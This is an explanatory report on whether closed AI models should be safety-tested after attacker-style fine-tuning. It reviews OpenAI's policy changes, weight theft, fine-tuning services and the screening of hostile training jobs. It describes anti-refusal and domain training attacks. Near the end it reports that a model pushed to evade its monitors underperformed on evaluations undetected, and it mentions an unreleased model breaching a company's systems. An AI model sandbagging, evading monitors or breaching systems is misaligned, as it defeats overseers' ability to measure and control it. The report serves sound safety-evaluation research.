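# Should closed AI models be tested as if attackers could fine-tune them?

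## The question and the terms it uses

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, run these tests before release. Testers usually give the model questions and tasks, sometimes with tools such as a web browser, and compare its score with a danger threshold the developer set in advance.

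Suppose a model scores below that level, and its developer offers it only through company servers. The company, a regulator or an outside testing body must then decide how widely the result applies. The testers used the model as it was, but someone who could retrain it might remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, or train it in virology, and the retrained model might score above the level. Customers ordinarily cannot retrain such a model as they please, so one can argue that the original score is what matters. But attackers have some ways around that restriction, and the developer may be unable to undo the damage afterwards. Whether the tests should include retraining depends on how plausible those ways are, and on how much more retraining would bring out than prompting already does.

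### Weights and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines and train it further. OpenAI's gpt-oss, published in 2025, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it, use it offline and change it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through controlled interfaces. These are chat products or APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another). Anthropic's Claude models are closed. A user sends a prompt, a server belonging to Anthropic or a partner runs the model, and the user gets back only text.

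Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks. Businesses do it for ordinary reasons, such as changing a chatbot's tone. A sample dataset in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* is designed to make a chatbot answer factual questions sarcastically. Small changes of this kind need little data. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

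Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried two hostile uses of fine-tuning on gpt-oss at OpenAI before its release, and describe them in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Anti-refusal training makes a model stop declining harmful requests, such as questions about dangerous pathogens. Domain training makes a model more capable in one field. For instance, an attacker might have it practise on hacking puzzles until it solves ones it couldn't solve before. Domain training need not look hostile, because practice in general science or computer security can raise the same skills. In a malicious fine-tuning test, testers fine-tune a model as a hostile holder of the weights might, then measure its dangerous capabilities.

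Prompting alone may miss a good deal of what a model can do. *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) opens with a 2023 passage in which Jain and colleagues argue that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin layer, which they call a wrapper, over abilities that remain in place, and a little further training on a relevant task revives the hidden abilities. If they are right, refusals are easy to remove, and a model that performs badly when prompted may still have the skill. Their argument also seems to imply a limit, since a little fine-tuning cannot revive a skill that the model never had. Long domain training on fresh expert material might still teach it something new.

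### Measuring what a model can do

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance they can from a model. A simple form is to give the model ten attempts at a problem and keep the best. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a suitable scaffold, a model that could otherwise only write about a network intrusion can attempt one by running commands, reading the results and trying again.

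Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers should approximate what an adversary could extract by using the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised limiting fine-tuning tests to such releases as a retreat from earlier commitments.

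A helpful-only model is a version of a model that follows instructions with little or no refusal. OpenAI used a helpful-only variant of its closed model o3 to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 by tricking it past its refusals or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train a model to help and to refuse at the same time, and then have to build a helpful-only version separately. Developers also label these versions loosely. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had reported tests of models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests, and that Anthropic had used the term "low-refusal" without stating how often the models refused. Readers therefore need a measured refusal rate to judge such a test.

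A good helpful-only model shows roughly what an attacker would gain from anti-refusal training. It does not show what domain training would add, and a fine-tuning test that measured this additional gain could change the conclusion about a closed model.

The verdict concerns a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or security. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. The Critical threshold requires safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human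 help. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Much of this testing aims to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union, describes a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

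Let *T* be the test score that stands for the threshold, *P* the best score that testers get by prompting a helpful-only model in a good scaffold, and *F* the best score that an attacker could get with domain training as well. An attacker who can fine-tune a model can also leave it alone, so *F* is at least as high as *P*. If *P* reaches *T*, testers can tell that the model is over the threshold without fine-tuning it. If *F* is below *T*, prompting also gives the right answer. Prompting alone gives the wrong answer only when *P* < *T* ≤ *F*. Nobody observes *F* directly. Testers can estimate it by doing the training themselves, though an attacker with more resources might score higher, or they can extrapolate from other models.

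### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what an attacker could do with a model, while a safeguard test measures whether the deployed product, with all its refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks, stops misuse. Hurel and colleagues list these as separate kinds of assessment, and OpenAI covers them in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. Bowen and colleagues call them pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluations and want developers to report both.

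Safeguard results and capability results are easy to confuse because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it declined to answer them. That is an excellent safeguard result, but it doesn't show whether the model could have answered the questions.

Bowen and colleagues consider four cases, based on whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it reliably refuses harmful requests. If a model has no dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably, they consider it likely safe to offer through an API and even to release openly. If it has no dangerous capabilities but complies with harmful requests, deployment may still be acceptable, though the developer will need better safeguards for a stronger successor. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be acceptable behind an API, provided the developer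 protects the weights and builds highly reliable safeguards before letting customers fine-tune it. A dangerous model that complies should not be deployed until its safeguards improve.

All these recommendations depend on a correct capability result. If testers clear a model using prompting alone when domain training would have taken it over the threshold, the advice that it is probably safe to publish is badly wrong. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that testers cannot always elicit a model's full capabilities. But their minimum standard for a pre-mitigation model is that it complies with every request it can fulfil, and a helpful-only model meets that standard without domain training.

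Fine-tuning has different roles in capability tests and safeguard tests. In a capability test, testers fine-tune the model because an attacker might, and because they want a better estimate of the most it could do. In a safeguard test, they use fine-tuning to attack the product, which is relevant only if the product lets customers fine-tune. They check whether the provider catches hostile training data and whether the model still refuses harmful requests after training.

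Filters, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they do not constrain someone who has stolen the weights. Refusal training carries over with the weights, but anti-refusal training can remove it. Strong results in safeguard tests are therefore almost no evidence about what a thief could do with the model.

### How an attacker could come to fine-tune a closed model

There are three routes:

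- **Fine-tuning service:** a customer pays for an interface through which the provider trains a closed model on the customer's data and keeps the weights.
- **Theft:** an outsider or an employee copies the weights without permission.
- **Later open release:** the developer itself publishes the weights of a model that it had previously tested and sold as closed.

| Route | Control over training data | Control over training method | Exposure to monitoring | Can the developer withdraw access? |
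|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Partial: the customer supplies the data, but the provider can reject it | Limited to the models and methods on offer | High: the provider can check the data, the trained model and its use | Yes |
| Theft | Full | Full, within the thief's skill and computing budget | None once the thief has a private copy | No reliable way |
| Later open release | Full | Full, within the user's skill and computing budget | None on the user's own machines | No |

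Providers' documentation supports the entries for fine-tuning services. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company screens customers' data before training and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then simulates conversations with the trained model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI checks each finished model in 13 categories and blocks it if it fails too often in any one of them, according to the company's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide.

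Providers also decide which models customers can fine-tune and by what method. Microsoft's 2026 list of models available for fine-tuning includes several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Only customers in a private preview can fine-tune GPT-5, and they can use only reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores on its answers. Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, for some of its closed Gemini models.

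Microsoft and OpenAI both screen for harmful content, such as violence or instructions for self-harm, but neither lists an increase in biological or hacking skill among its categories. These checks seem better suited to catching anti-refusal training than domain training, which can use innocent-looking material.

A provider can also close its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing. On May 7, 2026, it stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting, and on January 6, 2027, it will end new training jobs for its remaining self-serve customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until their base models retire, according to OpenAI's schedule.

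A developer has to act against theft before it happens. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, monitors access to them and uses controls such as approval by several people. These measures don't restrain someone who already has a copy. Similarly, after an open release, no one can roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are available for download, according to the International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote.

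Theft and open release look almost identical in the table, but they differ in who gets the model and when. A theft may give the weights to a single group, and the developer does not choose when it happens and may not notice it. An open release gives the weights to everyone, but the developer picks the date and can test again first. OpenAI lists releasing weights and enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date.

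### Why the choice matters to outside testers

An ordinary chat interface takes in text and returns text. Nothing a tester types into it changes the model's weights, so testers cannot use it to run a test that includes fine-tuning.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that developers can give testers into levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs, and it can include a helpful-only model with the filters switched off. Testers need grey-box access, which opens up some of the model's internals, to fine-tune on their own data. They need white-box access to change the training method itself by writing their own loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise). Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that users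 can modify, either because the weights are open or because the developer sells fine-tuning. That reasoning covers two of the three routes, but not theft.

A tester could not rely on the commercial fine-tuning service, because its screening may reject the data that a malicious fine-tuning test needs. Charnock and colleagues therefore specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning. The developer can allow this while keeping the weights on its own servers, either by providing a special interface or by having the tester work on site.

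In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators were mostly testing finished products through APIs, with safeguards in place. With only that access, evaluators can check what the product does when prompted, but they cannot directly check a developer's claim that the model would stay below a threshold after an attacker retrained it.

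## What developers' safety policies promise and what they have tested

In December 2023 OpenAI promised to test its models after fine-tuning them as an attacker might, with no exception for closed models. In April 2025 it replaced that promise with a weaker rule, under which the need to fine-tune depends on who will have access to the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was the main public critic of the change.

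### The 2023 promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four areas of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy (roughly, a model's ability to act and sustain itself without human direction). OpenAI planned to rate each model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, both before adding safeguards (the pre-mitigation rating) and after.

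OpenAI (2023) wanted its pre-mitigation rating to reflect the "worst known case", meaning a model tailored to the area under test. For that rating, it therefore promised to evaluate base models with carefully written prompts and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". Such a model, trained on the domain and with no refusals, is close to what a thief with some skill and computing power could produce.

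OpenAI reasoned that fine-tuning might bring out more ability in a given area than general testing would. It also planned to repeat the evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Taken literally, this plan meant building several specially trained models at several points while developing each new system, which would have been a lot of work.

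OpenAI would release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or lower. It used the pre-mitigation rating to guide security, so that a model rated high or critical would get suitable protection against exfiltration, the copying of its weights out of the company. This was sensible, because a company needs to know what a thief could do with a model before deciding how well to guard it.

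### The rule since April 2025

In version 2 of its framework, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI asks testers to adjust their methods to the "level of expected access" and gives the example of "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

For most closed models, the expected attacker is a customer who gets past the model's refusals, and testers can imitate that customer by using a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI no longer commits to training a model in virology or hacking before testing it, though it may still do so.

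The difference matters for a model that scores below the High threshold in biology when testers only prompt it, but would reach the threshold after a month of training on biology. Under the 2023 promise, the trained model's results would have counted towards the pre-mitigation rating. OpenAI would then have had to protect the weights as it would a dangerous model's, even if it could safely sell access through an API. Version 2 doesn't require testers to do this training. If they don't, the model will probably be rated below High, and OpenAI won't have to apply the security controls it requires at High, though it could still do so as a precaution.

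The change also affects OpenAI's safeguards, because in version 2 a single finding about capability determines both how the company protects the product from misuse and how it protects the weights from theft. Prompting a low-refusal model is a good way to estimate the risk from customers, but a weaker way to decide how much security the weights need, because anyone who steals them can also fine-tune them.

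OpenAI did keep its provision for reassessing a model when it enables fine-tuning or releases the weights. Whether it does a new assessment depends on whether the change makes the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, decides.

The provision can't help with theft. OpenAI makes no deployment decision when someone steals the weights, so nothing would prompt a fine-tuning test beforehand.

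Version 2 is also vague about whether tests should include fine-tuning when OpenAI plans to let customers fine-tune a closed model from the start. The general rule seems to call for it, because customers' expected access includes some training, but OpenAI's only example is a release of weights, so a tester could read the rule either way. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI lists fine-tuning access among the things it can limit to some users as a safeguard, so it evidently regards such access as a source of risk.

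According to a footnote in OpenAI's policy, if the company has determined that a model does not cross the High threshold, versions it later fine-tunes from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is practical for a company that makes many small variants, but it makes the first assessment more important. If that assessment wrongly clears a model, the error could carry over to all the versions fine-tuned from it.

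### Adler's objections

Before the change, Adler had already argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models' risks because they don't test task-specific versions, which developers train to show how capable a model can become at a dangerous task such as designing a new bioweapon. Adler praised OpenAI as the only company that had committed to testing such versions, but could not tell from OpenAI's public reports whether it was keeping the commitment.

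A public report that doesn't mention a fine-tuned version is weak evidence that no one tested one, since developers leave much out of such reports. Still, the promise was useful to outsiders only if they could check it. A reader who believed OpenAI's promise in 2024 would have assumed that a low rating accounted for fine-tuning, but according to Adler, the published evidence didn't support that assumption.

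A commenter named Daniel gave a harsher response to the post on the forum LessWrong. In 2022, when Daniel's team was starting work on dangerous-capability testing, Daniel told colleagues that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. The colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would become part of the work, but said they would use weaker techniques for the time being. Almost three years later, Daniel was surprised and sad that task-specific fine-tuning was still not normal practice.

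"Worse than useless" seems too strong for all such testing, since a model that crosses a danger threshold with prompting alone needs no further test. Daniel's complaint is stronger when a model scores below the threshold. A developer might then relax its security because of a test that left out the fine-tuning a thief would try, and it could end up less careful than if it had run no test.

Another commenter pointed out that no company has the most capable version of a model at release, because users later build better scaffolds around it. Adler accepted this, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in house and don't seem to test those either. The post also suggested that companies unwilling to test task-specific versions could make smaller improvements in the meantime.

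Adler's second criticism, made after OpenAI published version 2, was that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models without including this in the list of changes. The change log confirms this, as none of its twelve entries covers the removal. In the entry on elicitation, OpenAI describes the new approach as giving "more detail", with a range of techniques to approximate the high end of what attackers might manage.

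OpenAI listed another controversial change, the removal of persuasion from the framework, in the change log and gave its reasons in a separate passage. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, featured that removal in its headline. By contrast, a reader could learn about the fine-tuning change only by comparing the two versions or by coming across Adler's criticism of it.

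Adler conceded that it is better for a company to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. That seems right, because an honest weak policy at least lets a regulator or customer see what the tests leave out and ask for more. But this benefit depends on people noticing the change, so the concession supports the complaint about the change log.

### The case for OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's reasoning in version 2 is mostly that tests should match the threat. If the expected attacker has only an API without fine-tuning, testing a specially trained model would reveal a danger that the attacker can't bring about. A developer that withheld a product after every such result would sometimes hold back a useful system because of an attack that nobody could carry out through it.

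That argument is persuasive for ordinary customers but weak for anyone who steals the weights. OpenAI evidently takes theft seriously, since it requires extensive protection for the weights of any High model. But its elicitation rule covers only the access the company expects people to have.

OpenAI also had a practical reason to simplify its testing. It was releasing better models more often, partly because advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before, so it wanted automated evaluations that could keep pace with its releases, with occasional "deep dives" to check them. Training a separate model for each risk area before every release would fit badly with that schedule. But the schedule leaves room for an occasional fine-tuning test, perhaps one for each new generation of models, and the Safety Advisory Group can request any deep dive it likes.

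OpenAI says it allows for capabilities that a single round of elicitation may miss. This helps if the allowance is about as large as the gain from domain training, but nobody can tell whether it is without measuring that gain.

### Other developers

According to Adler, no other leading company had made a commitment like OpenAI's before April 2025. If so, OpenAI's policy change left no leading developer with a standing promise to test domain-trained versions of its closed models.

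OpenAI did borrow from competitors on other points. It notes that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The Anthropic and Meta tests that Bowen and colleagues examined used model versions with fewer refusals or guardrails, so they cannot show the effect of domain training.

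### The rewrite announced in 2026

Since version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has published one new framework, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. But OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework's chapter on risk assessment doesn't mention fine-tuned test versions, so it doesn't restore the 2023 promise.

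OpenAI has been revising its Preparedness Framework since at least August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the plan after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its announcement, OpenAI said the revision would bring together safeguards across training and deployment. It described monitoring, alignment and security measures but did not mention resuming fine-tuning tests of closed models.

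OpenAI wrote on September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The posts on its *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 included an updated Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 framework.

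### What recent test reports cover

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI said when it introduced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that it would keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. Under the framework, OpenAI also commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, though it may summarise or redact details for safety or commercial reasons.

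The word "safeguards" can be misleading in these cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of harmful conversations on the model without system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen requests and answers. The model still has its refusal training, and the tests check whether it behaves well without outside help. The jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk the model out of its refusals, use a similar arrangement. A good score on either set of tests therefore reflects how well one safeguard, the refusal training, works.

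An outside assessment shows how much refusals can change while the underlying model stays the same. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of one checkpoint, a saved state of the model during development. One variant had its biological classifiers switched off, and an early version of it rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test.

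SecureBio also received an unreleased "railfree" variant, which had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards. It found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable, with some changes for the better and some for the worse compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump. In its summary, SecureBio distinguishes the variants by their safeguards and doesn't mention any extra training in biology. Based on that description, the assessment is good evidence of what someone could get from the model by defeating its safeguards, but much weaker evidence of what they could get by training its weights.

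The versions that appear in such reports differ in what the developer has taken away and what it has added:

| Version tested | Safeguards removed | Training added | What the result helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production model | None | None | What an ordinary customer can get |
| Model with classifiers off | Filters around the model | None | How well the model's own refusals hold |
| Railfree or helpful-only model | Filters and most or all refusals | None in the dangerous field | What an attacker gets by defeating the safeguards |
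| Specialised product | Depends on the product | Usually training for legitimate work in one field | Roughly what domain training can add |
| Malicious fine-tuning test, as with gpt-oss | Refusals | Domain training for misuse | What a hostile holder of the weights could reach |

OpenAI now builds specialised models for customers, and these deserve more attention here than they have received. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, reports dangerous-capability tests of a life sciences model. The biological and chemical evaluations include troubleshooting in virology, predicting how proteins function, and a screen for coronaviruses' ability to enter cells. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on November 5.

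Such tests partly address Adler's complaint about specialised versions. Comparing the scores of a specialised model and a general model of the same generation on the same test gives a rough estimate of what specialisation adds. That estimate could be too high for attackers, because few of them have OpenAI's data and expertise. It could also be too low, because a company making a product for scientists has no reason to train it for weapons work and may leave refusals in place during the test.

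### Reading a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) covers capability results and safeguards in separate parts, which makes it a convenient example. A reader checking whether the tests accounted for fine-tuning would start with the part on capabilities in the tracked categories.

The headings in the capabilities part of the card indicate which thresholds the evaluations address. Biology has one group of evaluations for the High threshold and another for Critical. The cybersecurity evaluations are for Critical, and those for AI self-improvement are for High. The card also includes "additional informational assessments", which, judging by their title, seem to be background to the decision.

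For each group, the reader should check which version of the model was tested. A railfree or helpful-only version with a stated refusal rate is better than one that merely lacks system-level safeguards. "Fine-tuned" may mean only that the developer trained the model to stop refusing. If a test allows for domain training, its description should name the field and roughly describe the data and the amount of training. If a card describes no such training, it is safest to assume the result came from prompting alone.

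Readers can also check why a developer left domain training out of its assessment. For a closed model, a developer following OpenAI's rule might explain that customers cannot fine-tune it. That is a fair reason if the assessment covers only the API product. If the developer also uses the result to decide how strongly to protect the weights, it should explain why someone who stole them would be limited to prompting.

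A fine-tuning test could not raise Astra's cybersecurity rating, because OpenAI has already placed the model at Critical, its highest threshold. Omitting the test matters much more when a model is found to fall just short of Critical in biology, or of High in self-improvement, because fine-tuning might push it over the threshold.

The GPT-6 Astra card gives a further reason for caution about low scores, because when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra otherwise violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Version 2 already calls for testers to either find an elicitation method that overcomes such underperformance or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's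 ability. Training the model on the task is one method they could try, and the reason for trying it applies even if no attacker ever gets the weights.

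## Fine-tuning services as a reason to test

Under OpenAI's current rule, testers match their methods to the access the company expects people to have. A fine-tuning service gives paying customers some ability to train a closed model, so it is the most straightforward reason to include fine-tuning in that model's tests. The strength of this reason depends on how much of the training customers control and which models the provider offers for fine-tuning. The range of models offered changed a good deal during 2026.

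### What the customer does and what the provider controls

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer first prepares a file of example prompts, each with the answer the model should give. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model from the provider's list, chooses a training method and starts the job, which can take minutes or hours. A sample job with a tiny dataset in OpenAI's guide took about 15 minutes. The customer then gets an identifier for the new model and uses it to send the model prompts through the API.

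The provider decides which base models to offer and screens the data before training. When a customer's file fails Microsoft's screening, the company names the types of harm it found, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job. The customer can then fix the data and try again. This helps an honest business with a few bad examples in its file, but it also lets a hostile customer try again.

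Customers must also use the provider's training methods. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists supervised fine-tuning, a version of it for images, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for complex tasks in a specialised field, such as medical diagnosis. It is also the closest of these methods to domain training for misuse, because it improves the model through repeated attempts at hard problems.

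Customers can change only a few settings within each method. Google Cloud offers three for supervised fine-tuning: the number of passes through the data, the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) and the size of the adapter, a small set of extra numbers that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Microsoft describes a similar method, which approximates a large matrix of changes with a lower-rank one. For example, a full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 approximation is the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

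This limit probably restricts domain training more than anti-refusal training. According to Google Cloud, a larger adapter lets the model learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training. Removing refusals is a fairly simple change, whereas teaching a model a difficult field may need more capacity than the service allows.

A model that passes the provider's checks after training is still subject to filters and monitoring when people use it. Since November 11, 2026, companies that resell Gemini have been able to tag each request with an anonymous identifier for the end user, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google can then act against one abusive user without cutting off the reseller's whole project.

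Someone who holds the weights faces none of these controls, and can train every weight instead of a small adapter.

Let *C* be the best score a customer could reach through the service with its screening on. Someone who holds the weights could in principle do any training the service allows, so *C* is no higher than *F*, the best score an attacker could get with domain training. *C* may even be lower than *P*, the best score from prompting a helpful-only model, if the screening keeps the model's refusals in place. A test that bypasses the screening estimates *F*, so it may overstate what customers can achieve.

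### How well screening works

Researchers have found such screening imperfect. To improve on it, Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an AI auditor that inspects a fine-tuning job before the provider deploys the model (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, 2025). They tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, auditing each 20 times. With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the harmful fine-tunes, with false alarms on 1% of the benign ones. When it could only ask the finished model a standard set of harmful questions, it detected 19.4% at the same false-alarm rate.

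Accepting more false alarms hardly helped the full auditor, which detected 60.1% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. With no false alarms, it detected only 6.2%. A second-level auditor that drew on ten earlier audits, with fewer tools, did much better, detecting 49.4% without a false alarm. Even so, Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could often evade their detector.

The 56.2% detection rate covers only harmful fine-tunes that had already passed OpenAI's existing checks, so a provider that combined those checks with the auditor would presumably catch a larger share of all hostile jobs. The 1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it reflects one false alarm in 100 audits of just five benign fine-tunes.

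Even a 1% false-alarm rate could burden a commercial service. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are hostile. At the study's rates, the auditor would flag five or six hostile jobs and about 100 honest ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. A provider would need staff to review the alarms, or would have to turn away many honest customers.

The study also leaves domain training largely unexamined. The harmful fine-tunes all made a model more willing to give harmful answers, and one of the benign fine-tunes trained a model on proteins and disease. A detector could do well on this set and still miss a customer who was training a model to be better at biology.

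### Which models customers can fine-tune

OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in May 2026. On July 2, 2026, it excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The service stops accepting new jobs on January 6, 2027.

OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune fewer models than before. The *Model optimization* guide lists GPT-4.1 models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, the only one with reinforcement fine-tuning, but no GPT-5 model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of October 23, 2026, for GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January 6 deadline will have little more than a week to use the result.

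OpenAI's schedule includes no reason for the closure. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer guessed that OpenAI might be trying to save money. Without a stated safety reason, it would be unwise to assume that OpenAI will never open such a service again.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its platform, Foundry, and is keeping fine-tuning there for longer. Customers can train GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027, and use the trained versions until October 14, according to Microsoft's retirement schedule. Microsoft also extended GPT-4o training for its current customers. Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) through fine-tuned versions of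 GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

More importantly for capability tests, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to "gated" general availability in May, so approved customers can use it in production (Microsoft, 2026). GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is far behind GPT-6.2 Astra. But because Foundry offers GPT-5 fine-tuning, checking only OpenAI's own service won't show an evaluator whether customers can fine-tune an OpenAI model.

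Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. It made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite on October 19, 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which lets customers write their own scoring rules in code, has been in preview for 3.5 Flash since June. Google Cloud released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18 without announcing fine-tuning for any of them.

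The Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, but they are still capable. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model scores 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Its predecessor, 3.7 Flash, scored 81.6%. Google has also previously let customers fine-tune a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a question on Google's developer forum, a customer described running fine-tuned versions of it in a live product.

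Customers have been able to fine-tune Anthropic's models through Amazon's Bedrock platform, but only in a very limited way. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its family. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists no other Claude model and limits Haiku's training to one region, in Oregon. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model reached the end of its life in that region on September 10, 2026. That appears to leave no Claude model that customers can fine-tune, though they can still fine-tune several of Amazon's own closed Nova models.

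| Developer | Where customers can fine-tune | Closed models | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o | Active existing customers only; new jobs end January 6, 2027 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 | GPT-4o for current customers; GPT-5 by approval |
| Google | Google Cloud | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.8 Flash | Reinforcement fine-tuning of 3.5 Flash in preview |
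| Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock, formerly | Claude 3 Haiku | Ended in the training region on September 10, 2026 |
| Amazon | Amazon Bedrock | Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro | Training in one region |

Smaller developers also reach customers through these platforms. Microsoft's list of models for fine-tuning includes Ministral-3B, a small model from the French developer Mistral. Microsoft and Google Cloud sell access to xAI's Grok models, but their announcements of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 cover ordinary use and do not mention fine-tuning.

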